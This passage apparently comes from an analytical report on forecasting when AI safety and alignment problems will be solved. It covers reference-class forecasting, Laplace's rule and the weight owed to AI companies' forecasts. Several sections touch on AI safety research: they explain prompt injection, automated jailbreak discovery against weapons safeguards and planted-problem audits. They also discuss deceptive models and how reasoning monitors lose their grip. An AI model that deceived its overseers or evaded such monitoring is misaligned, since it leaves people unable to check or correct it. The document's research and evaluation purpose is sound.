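The standard example is one of Kahneman's own projects. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of weekly meetings they had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. In his account, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

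One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert in developing curricula, and his estimate was as hopeful as the others. Kahneman then asked him how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. They carried on anyway. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

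Fox knew all this when he wrote down his first estimate but, like Buehler's students, he didn't connect it with his own project until Kahneman asked. However, an outsider who had never worked on a curriculum could not have supplied the figures.

Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's estimate of seven to ten years and the actual eight a fluke, and doesn't count it as evidence for the method. Fox was relying only on his own memory of past cases. Kahneman claims only that past cases give a rough idea of the answer, and here they were enough to show that two years was far too short.

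### Reference-class forecasting in use

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for construction budgets. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, sets out three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how the results in that class were distributed.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

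For British road schemes, the comparison group was 172 finished projects, four-fifths of which had exceeded their budgets by 32% or less. A planner can use these figures to set a budget without predicting what will go wrong. An 80% chance of staying within budget requires adding 32%, which brings a £100 million motorway to £132 million, and a 50% chance requires adding 15%.

Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risks and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants working for the Scottish Parliament instead based their adjustment on cost overruns in past rail projects. They found that the budget would have to be 40% above the basic cost, or £357 million, to have an even chance of being enough, and 57% above it, or £400 million, to have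 an 80% chance.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% in an earlier government study of 50 large projects to 5% in 39 later transport projects. British planners had aimed for half of the later projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. American planners, who instead simulated each project's risks, aimed for 70% and achieved 53%.

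These results are encouraging, but they leave out projects that governments cancelled or had not finished. The later British projects also ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so correcting the average did little to help predict the cost of any single project. The transport ministry applied the method only to costs. Park's results are therefore weak evidence about dates, though a base rate was more accurate than clinical investigators' own forecasts about deadlines.

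Other studies are mostly favourable. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles in *Reference class forecasting*. In several, the method beat the usual ways of estimating costs, but Iceland's road authority already forecast well enough that it had little need for the method. A Danish public project costing 23.6 billion kroner missed its objectives despite using the method, according to *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (Themsen, 2019). Sponsors can also cheat by submitting a lower first estimate when they know someone will add a percentage later.

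### One problem, several classes

The main objection is that any project belongs to many classes, and the forecast depends on which one is used. A narrower class contains past cases that more closely resemble the new one, but fewer of them. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which narrower classes gave more accurate but less reliable forecasts. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so the obvious class is empty, and one group of researchers proposed using other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, which are the ones with unsolved safety problems.

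Suppose a safety problem has been open for ten years, and we want the chance that somebody solves it within the next four. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an answer without any comparison cases. Let p be the chance of a solution in any one year. If we start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of ten years without a solution is the average of (1 − p)¹⁰ over all those values, and the chance of fourteen such years is the average of (1 − p)¹⁴:

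∫₀¹ (1 − p)¹⁰ dp = 1/11

∫₀¹ (1 − p)¹⁴ dp = 1/15

Dividing the second by the first gives an 11/15 chance that a problem that has lasted ten years will last four more. The chance of a solution within those four years is therefore 4/15, or about 27%. In general, a problem that has been open for n years has an m/(n + m + 1) chance of being solved within m more.

This assumes that the chance is the same every year, however many people are working on the problem and however good their tools. It also assumes that a problem is solved in a single event and stays solved. The starting assumption about p is far too optimistic for a hard problem, since it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. The answer also depends on which year we start counting from. Researchers described the weakness of image classifiers in 2013, so for robustness n would be 13 in 2026, and the answer would drop to 22%.

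Computer security is another possible comparison. Defenders fix one flaw and attackers look for another, so the field is never finished. In an invented example, an analyst lists 20 security problems that had each been open for ten years and finds that none was closed for good in the next four. Laplace's rule would then put the chance of closing a similar problem in four years at (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 5%. Security can still improve without being solved. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited are growing significantly more slowly than databases of known ones. A forecaster who counted only exploited flaws would therefore get a more hopeful picture than one who counted all known flaws.

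Comparison with aviation suggests steady improvement, since accidents there have become rarer over decades. Suppose the accident rate falls by 7% a year. After four years it will be 25% lower, so a milestone of "a fifth fewer accidents" will very likely have been met. A milestone of "a tenth as many accidents" would take about 32 years. A forecast based on aviation therefore depends almost entirely on what level of safety counts as solved.

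Depending on the years included, open mathematical problems are either the most hopeful comparison or one of the least hopeful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. At the earlier rate of less than one a year, fewer than four of the 100 would be resolved in four years. If 32% of the remaining problems were resolved every six months, only about 5% (0.68⁸) would still be open after four years.

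| Comparison | What counts as solved | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | Any lasting solution | 27% |
| Computer security (invented list) | A flaw closed for good | 5% |
| Aviation, if accidents fall 7% a year | A fifth fewer accidents | Close to 100% |
| Aviation, if accidents fall 7% a year | A tenth as many accidents | Close to 0% |
| Mathematics, 1992–2025 | A proof or disproof | Under 4% |
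| Mathematics, second half of 2026 | A proof or disproof | 95% |

Mathematics also shows how Laplace's rule can fail when the yearly chance of a solution changes. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, so at the end of 2025 the rule gave a 1 in 168 chance that someone would prove it in 2026. An Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved it on 20 November. One such surprise is weak evidence against the rule, because there are many old problems and some will be solved in any year. Thirty-two solutions among the hundred problems in six months are much harder to explain, since the rule would have predicted about one if each problem had been open for fifty years.

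### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to safety

A mathematician can recognise a correct answer without knowing how to find one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, and that 42% came with a complete, computer-checked proof. One of these, about the function that governs how prime numbers are spaced, has a 199-page proof, but the formal statement of what it proves is only nine lines long, so a specialist can read the statement and let a machine check the proof. Nobody has a comparably short formal statement of what it would mean for an AI system to pursue its users' aims reliably.

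Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed answer. An AI can make a thousand wrong attempts at such a problem with little harm, since it needs only one right answer. Most safety claims can't be checked this way, because good results don't rule out a failure in a new situation and rare accidents take years to count.

It is easy, however, to check whether an attack makes a model misbehave. The skills that produced the wave of mathematics may therefore help people find weaknesses sooner than they help people prove that none remain. This needn't favour attackers in the end, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix faults. But a forecast based on mathematics would not account for the difference between finding weaknesses and proving that there are none.

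Conditions in 2026 also matter, because if AI systems can do years of research in months, a safety problem's slow progress in the past may be weak evidence of how fast it will move in the next four years. The comparison with mathematics is best for the parts of safety that people can state exactly, such as proving that a program never performs a forbidden operation, and worst for open-ended claims about how a system will behave among people who are trying to fool it.

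### Who should choose the cases?

Insiders are better placed to see which features matter. An engineer may know that a problem which looks like a software bug is a contest with attackers, or that a new reactor has the same weak component as three older ones. An outsider may group cases because they share a name or an industry. But an insider who knows many ways in which a project is special can use them to reject every unwelcome comparison. A company that wants to promise a solution in four years can cite real statistics from mathematics, and a critic who thinks it impossible can cite real statistics from computer security.

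None of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed settles whether insiders or outsiders choose better cases. They describe dividing the work: a forecaster gathers a large pool of past cases, experts judge how similar each one is to the new project, and the most similar cases get more weight. Outsiders could gather the cases and insiders could rate them, provided the insiders do so before seeing how long each case took. Weighting doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Equal weights on the 5% from security and the 95% from recent mathematics give 50%, while someone who thinks security is nine times as relevant gets 14%.

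The best protection is to fix the class and the rule for counting successes before anyone knows the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for mathematics in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. The best model solved 3% and the others solved none. When the outcomes are already known, each side can ask whether it would still accept the class if the answer had come out the other way.

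Fixing the list of cases in advance also keeps the failures on it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reports of AI results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's 372 results came from roughly 4,000 problems that it had given the model. The model made progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. In the second half of 2026, the success rate in mathematics was 3%, 6% or 32%, depending on which problems, models and budgets a forecaster counted.

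Abandoned projects also affect forecast dates. Suppose the teams Fox remembered that did finish were spread evenly between seven and ten years. The median finishing team took eight and a half years. But 40% of the teams never finished, so it took nine and a half years for half of all the teams to be done. If the failure rate had been above 50%, the share of teams that finished would never have reached half, but a forecaster who looked only at finished textbooks would still expect one in eight and a half years.

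A forecaster should try several classes and publish all the results, with the reasons for choosing each class. If five reasonable classes all give between 15% and 30%, which one is best hardly matters to a regulator. If the results range from 4% to 95%, as they do here, an average of about 50% would mostly reflect which classes were chosen, even though it would look like a considered judgement. The regulator would do better to ask what evidence would show, within a year or so, whether the problem is behaving more like security or mathematics.

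## How much weight to give AI companies' forecasts on alignment

A regulator who wants evidence about alignment has to get much of it from the AI companies, because they build the systems and employ many of the people who study them. The companies have given few dates for solving alignment or related safety problems, and most of those dates are goals rather than forecasts.

### What the companies have said

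OpenAI set the best-known goal in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, and said success was not guaranteed. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. On leaving, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The four years end in July 2027, so it is too early to say that OpenAI missed the goal. But the date depended on the disbanded team and its budget, much as the fusion committees' dates depended on theirs.

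In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations, in which a chatbot states invented facts, would be "largely eliminated" by 2025. He didn't say what error rate would count as "largely", which leaves some room to argue that he was right. But OpenAI's researchers wrote in September 2025 that even their newest model still hallucinated, and on any ordinary reading of the forecast, the date he gave was too early.

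Companies can be pessimistic too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it will follow them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. OpenAI was then offering a browser whose AI agent reads web pages, so it also had a reason to lower expectations.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave both a goal and a forecast for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. For his forecast, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, within five to ten years, which means between 2030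 and 2035.

The two milestones are very similar, but the goal is at least two years earlier than the forecast. Amodei also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so people might first need the tool at roughly the date of the goal, before he expected to have it. A news story that quoted only the 2027 goal would make him sound much more optimistic than he was.

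| Made | Who | Milestone and date | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Suleyman | Hallucinations largely gone by 2025 | Forecast | Missed |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Core problems of aligning superintelligence solved by July 2027 | Goal | Open, but the team is gone |
| April 2025 | Amodei | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems by 2027 | Goal | Open |
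| April 2025 | Amodei | "MRI for AI" by 2030–2035 | Forecast | Open |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Prompt injection never fully solved | Forecast without a date | A full solution could refute it, but nothing could confirm it |

"By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year, so the deadline for Amodei's goal is either a few weeks or about a year away.

### How Anthropic's shorter goals turned out

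One missed forecast is far too little evidence to measure a bias. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals begun in February 2026, provides a longer record. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of each finished or abandoned goal, sometimes with a stated confidence.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Result, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
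| Finish a report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Done on 29 March |
| Choose and start long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Done by 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Done |
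| Uphold the constitution, the principles for its Claude models | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Match outside testers at finding ways around its weapons safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October |

Anthropic met most of these goals within about a week of the original date, a much better record than the clinical investigators had with their deadlines. But several of the goals were tasks the company could finish just by deciding to do them, such as writing a report or choosing a project. Meeting them is evidence that Anthropic does what it plans, but only weak evidence that it can predict when a research problem will be solved.

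The last goal in the table was real research, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it. The company built an automated system to find "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. It compared the system with the outside testers it pays to find such tricks, using eight questions on each of three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic had described this comparison in advance, which makes the success persuasive. However, the result measures how well the company finds attacks and doesn't show that few remain.

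The constitution goal was the only one mainly about alignment. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it would keep the constitution up to date and check training data against it. It had high confidence in the parts of its model behavior assessments that didn't involve interpretability, and moderate confidence in the parts that did. The interpretability work went roughly as planned, and all the company's recent reports on new models include evidence from it. Anthropic had also planned to test its own arguments that its models are safe, partly by checking whether its methods catch models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did some of this, but less than it had intended, even though the work seems to belong to the high-confidence part. It also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

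Anthropic has not yet replaced the goal. In October it listed dated goals for security, safeguards, monitoring and policy, but none for alignment, and said it was reflecting on which alignment goals work best. It thought AI systems might be able to do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Dropping a poor goal can be sensible, but for now outsiders have no dated alignment milestone to hold the company to.

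### Insiders disagree about interpretability

Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would probably not give a highly reliable way to detect deception in superintelligent AI. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal workings would be much harder to fake. Nanda once accepted this, but came to think that the tools make too many errors and that observing a model's behaviour has equally serious problems. He recommended using both. If two methods each miss one problem in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a hundred.

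Amodei and Nanda could both be right, because they set different standards. Amodei's goal is to detect "most" problems, while Nanda suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Suppose a team plants known problems in models and asks auditors to find them. If the auditors find the first five out of five, we can be 95% confident that they would detect more than half of such problems, because a coin would come up heads five times in a row only 3% of the time. To show a 99.9% detection rate with the same confidence, they would have to find about 3,000 out of 3,000:

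ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Even then, the result would apply only to problems like the planted ones. Amodei describes a small exercise of this kind in which several teams found a problem that colleagues had planted, some with the help of interpretability tools. It was an encouraging start, but his goal has no agreed list of problems or minimum score.

Insiders also disagree about what is inside the models. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, one of the simple units that make up a neural network, would stand for something recognisable. Amodei's essay gives the standard account at the time, which was that most neurons in language models mix many unrelated concepts. This mixing, called superposition, was thought to occur because the network has more concepts than neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and found over 30 million in one commercial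 model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this account was mostly wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that, when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models and tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress over three years. Cammarata calls the new account a working hypothesis and says the exact share depends on what counts as one job.

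Other researchers have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that a model's workings can be described as compactly with neurons as with the concepts a second model extracts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic research programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Goodfire's own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concluded in November that people can describe neurons concisely and predict how they will behave.

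The strongest numerical challenge came from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons each needs to process a token (a word or part of a word) almost as well as it does with all of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. So each neuron may be readable, but larger models have many more to read. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some probably do.

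Readable neurons would not by themselves meet Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems. If a bad behaviour depended on 20 neurons, and each had an independent 90% chance of being readable, an auditor could read all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But the auditor might need only a few of them, so the tools are better judged by how they perform in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples. These results are useful but fall well short of Amodei's goal.

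Two of the main company interpretability teams have changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems it could help with directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, and now gives more priority to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

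Anthropic could still meet its 2027 goal despite the change, since detecting problems may not require full understanding. But its specialists moved away from full understanding in the same year that Goodfire's became more hopeful about it. Goodfire has a commercial reason for hope, though its *On Optimism for Interpretability* concedes that "success is not guaranteed". Nanda's pessimism is more notable because it concerns his own speciality. Insiders therefore give different answers about when interpretability will work.

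### What makes alignment different

Alignment has no agreed test, whereas driverless cars can be judged by crashes per mile and a clinical trial by its primary outcome. Testing on problems deliberately planted in a model is a reasonable substitute, but a model could have a problem that nobody has thought to plant.

A test can also stop working as models improve. Many developers look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A company could therefore reach an alignment milestone with one model and have to start again with the next.

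No regulator has defined an endpoint for alignment as the FDA does for a drug, so developers largely judge their own success. Every entry in the last column of the Anthropic table is the company's own verdict. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review of the company's safety policy, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. It also criticizes the roadmap for containing public goals instead of commitments. However, a goal that keeps its original wording is more useful for scoring forecasts than a vague commitment.

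The last difference is that AI may speed up the research. If so, the time that past safety problems took could be a poor guide to how long alignment will take. Companies have given mixed evidence about the size of this effect. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

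In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means using AI to help design, train and debug its successors.

These statements could both be true. AI could contribute a lot to progress while the overall rate stayed steady, for example if other sources of progress were shrinking. Things may also have changed in the month between the two statements. But a reader who saw only the October report would expect much less help from AI than one who saw only the interview. The audience may matter too, since a slow rate reassures people worried about safety, while a fast one impresses customers and investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found a similar pattern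 among stock analysts, who told different audiences different things. Here a company's report and its chief's interview differ in tone, which is weaker evidence of tailoring to an audience than one person giving two incompatible numbers.

METR, an outside group, found a clearer effect at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the change. Mowshowitz relays these estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR had deep access to the company and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, which makes METR's reasoning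 harder for outsiders to check than its independence.

Faster research doesn't necessarily mean that a method for controlling a dangerous capability will arrive before the capability does. Suppose that at the old pace the capability is three years away and the method is six. If all research doubles in speed, the capability arrives in one and a half years and the method in three. The capability still comes first, but the dangerous period between them shrinks from three years to one and a half. Now suppose that half of the method's original six years consists of waiting to see whether failures occur, which faster research can't shorten. The method then takes four and a half years, and the dangerous period still lasts three years.

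### Turning a company's date into a probability

A reader can weigh a company's statement in three steps, the first of which is to turn it into a question that someone could check. For Amodei's goal, the question could be, "By 31 December 2027, will independent auditors using interpretability tools find at least 80% of 50 problems that another team has planted in a leading model, with no more than five false alarms?" Anthropic might prefer other numbers, but it would have to choose some. The company must also give a probability, because a goal doesn't include one. Amodei never said how likely he thought the 2027 goal was to be met.

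The second step is to correct the insider's probability for past bias, and the third is to combine it with an outside estimate. That could come from superforecasters, or from past cases by way of Laplace's rule. Both steps work best in log-odds, a different scale for probabilities:

log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Subtracting a fixed amount from a forecast's log-odds cannot push the forecast below 0%. Subtracting 40 percentage points worked for the invented forecaster Ben only because all his answers were 60% or higher.

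Suppose an insider gives an alignment milestone a 70% chance and an outsider gives it 20%. Their log-odds are 0.85 and −1.39. No AI company has published enough alignment forecasts to show its own bias, so we borrow one from the clinical investigators. On average they gave their trials a 59.6% chance of a positive result, and 43.3% had one. In log-odds those figures are 0.39 and −0.27, so the investigators were too optimistic by 0.66. The correction and the average are then:

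0.85 − 0.66 = 0.19, or 55%

(0.19 − 1.39) / 2 = −0.60, or 35%

The same investigators were much more optimistic about deadlines. On average, they gave trials a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, but only 13.4% did. Assuming AI companies share that bias instead gives a very different answer.

| Bias borrowed from | Insider's 70% becomes | Average with the outsider's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 43% |
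| Trial results | 55% | 35% |
| Trial recruitment | 32% | 25% |
| Trial deadlines | 12% | 16% |

Each person's original forecast is the same in every row, so the choice of borrowed correction changes the combined forecast, about as much as the choice of whom to trust does. With the trial-result correction, raising the insider's weight from a quarter to three-quarters raises the combined forecast from 27% to 45%. With the deadline correction, the same change lowers it from 18% to 14%, because the correction puts the insider's forecast below the outsider's.

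The deadline correction seems to fit a question that ends "by 31 December 2027" better, although trials often run late because they have to wait for patients, which an interpretability team doesn't. The result correction suits a question about whether a method will pass a test at all. For a milestone that needs the method to work and to work on time, neither is obviously right, and reporting "16% to 35%" is more honest than choosing a number in the middle. With that range, a regulator would know not to plan on the date, but not how much to spend on a backup.

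The calculation also has smaller problems. It treats the outsider as unbiased and assumes that the two forecasts rest on different information, although the outsider may have started from the company's own announcement. It also applies a bias measured across hundreds of investigators to one person, who may be far more careful.

### Objections from insiders and outsiders

An insider could object that the correction may even go in the wrong direction. Forecasters of AI capabilities have mostly expected too little progress, and the one scored forecast about robustness was less than two years too early. If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers spent years believing their problem was harder than it was, and an outsider who relied on the slow progress of those years would have made the same mistake. The field has also been tiny, with fewer than 150 people working on interpretability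 full time by the guess in Goodfire's essay, so more staff, or AI systems doing the same work, could change its pace. Nanda himself said he couldn't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

This is a good reason to use a wider range but a weaker reason to drop the correction. The forecasts that came out too low were about benchmark performance, and a company's date for its own safety work is more like a trial investigator's deadline.

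Insiders can also argue that they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. METR's assessment supports them, since METR found the redacted material the most informative. But METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. That uncertainty makes private information less of an advantage for insiders' forecasts.

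Outsiders object that the averaging itself rewards exaggeration. If the insider had said 95% instead of 70%, the combined answer using the trial-result correction would have been 61% instead of 35%. A company that knew its forecasts would be averaged could move the answer past 50% just by sounding more confident. The procedure doesn't prevent this the first time, but over many forecasts exaggeration works against the company. If it says 95% and is right half the time, it will have a large measured bias of its own, which readers can use instead of the borrowed one.

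Until such a record exists, it makes sense to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. A chief executive's prediction that safety problems will be solved soon helps to sell the product, while a specialist who doubts their own field may be risking their funding. OpenAI's statement about prompt injection falls between the two, because admitting the problem could put off customers but also makes later failures easier to excuse.

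### What companies could publish to earn more weight

The easiest improvement would be for companies to state their confidence in numbers. Anthropic's "high" and "moderate" confidence could mean 90% and 60%, or 80% and 70%, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from them. A company could publish the probability of meeting each goal by its target date and by a year later, so that readers could tell a short delay from a failure.

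A company could also ask the people who run its tests for anonymous forecasts before the chief executive announces a date, then publish them once that date has passed. If the staff's median was much later than the announced date, readers would learn something about both forecasts. If the two agreed and were both wrong, the chief executive would be less likely to have deliberately understated the time needed.

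Twenty forecasts would be enough to reveal a large bias. If a company gave each of 20 unrelated milestones a 70% chance and reached only eight, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 200 tries. The milestones would need to include hard research problems, since a company could otherwise build a good record by predicting routine tasks, such as finishing its reports.

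Someone other than the developer should decide whether each milestone has been reached. For planted-problem tests, an outside group could choose the problems, keep them secret and publish both the misses and the successes. Evaluators will also need to show more of their evidence. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where its conclusions rest on redacted material. Anthropic has said it will embed independent evaluators in the company and give them deeper access than outsiders usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence.
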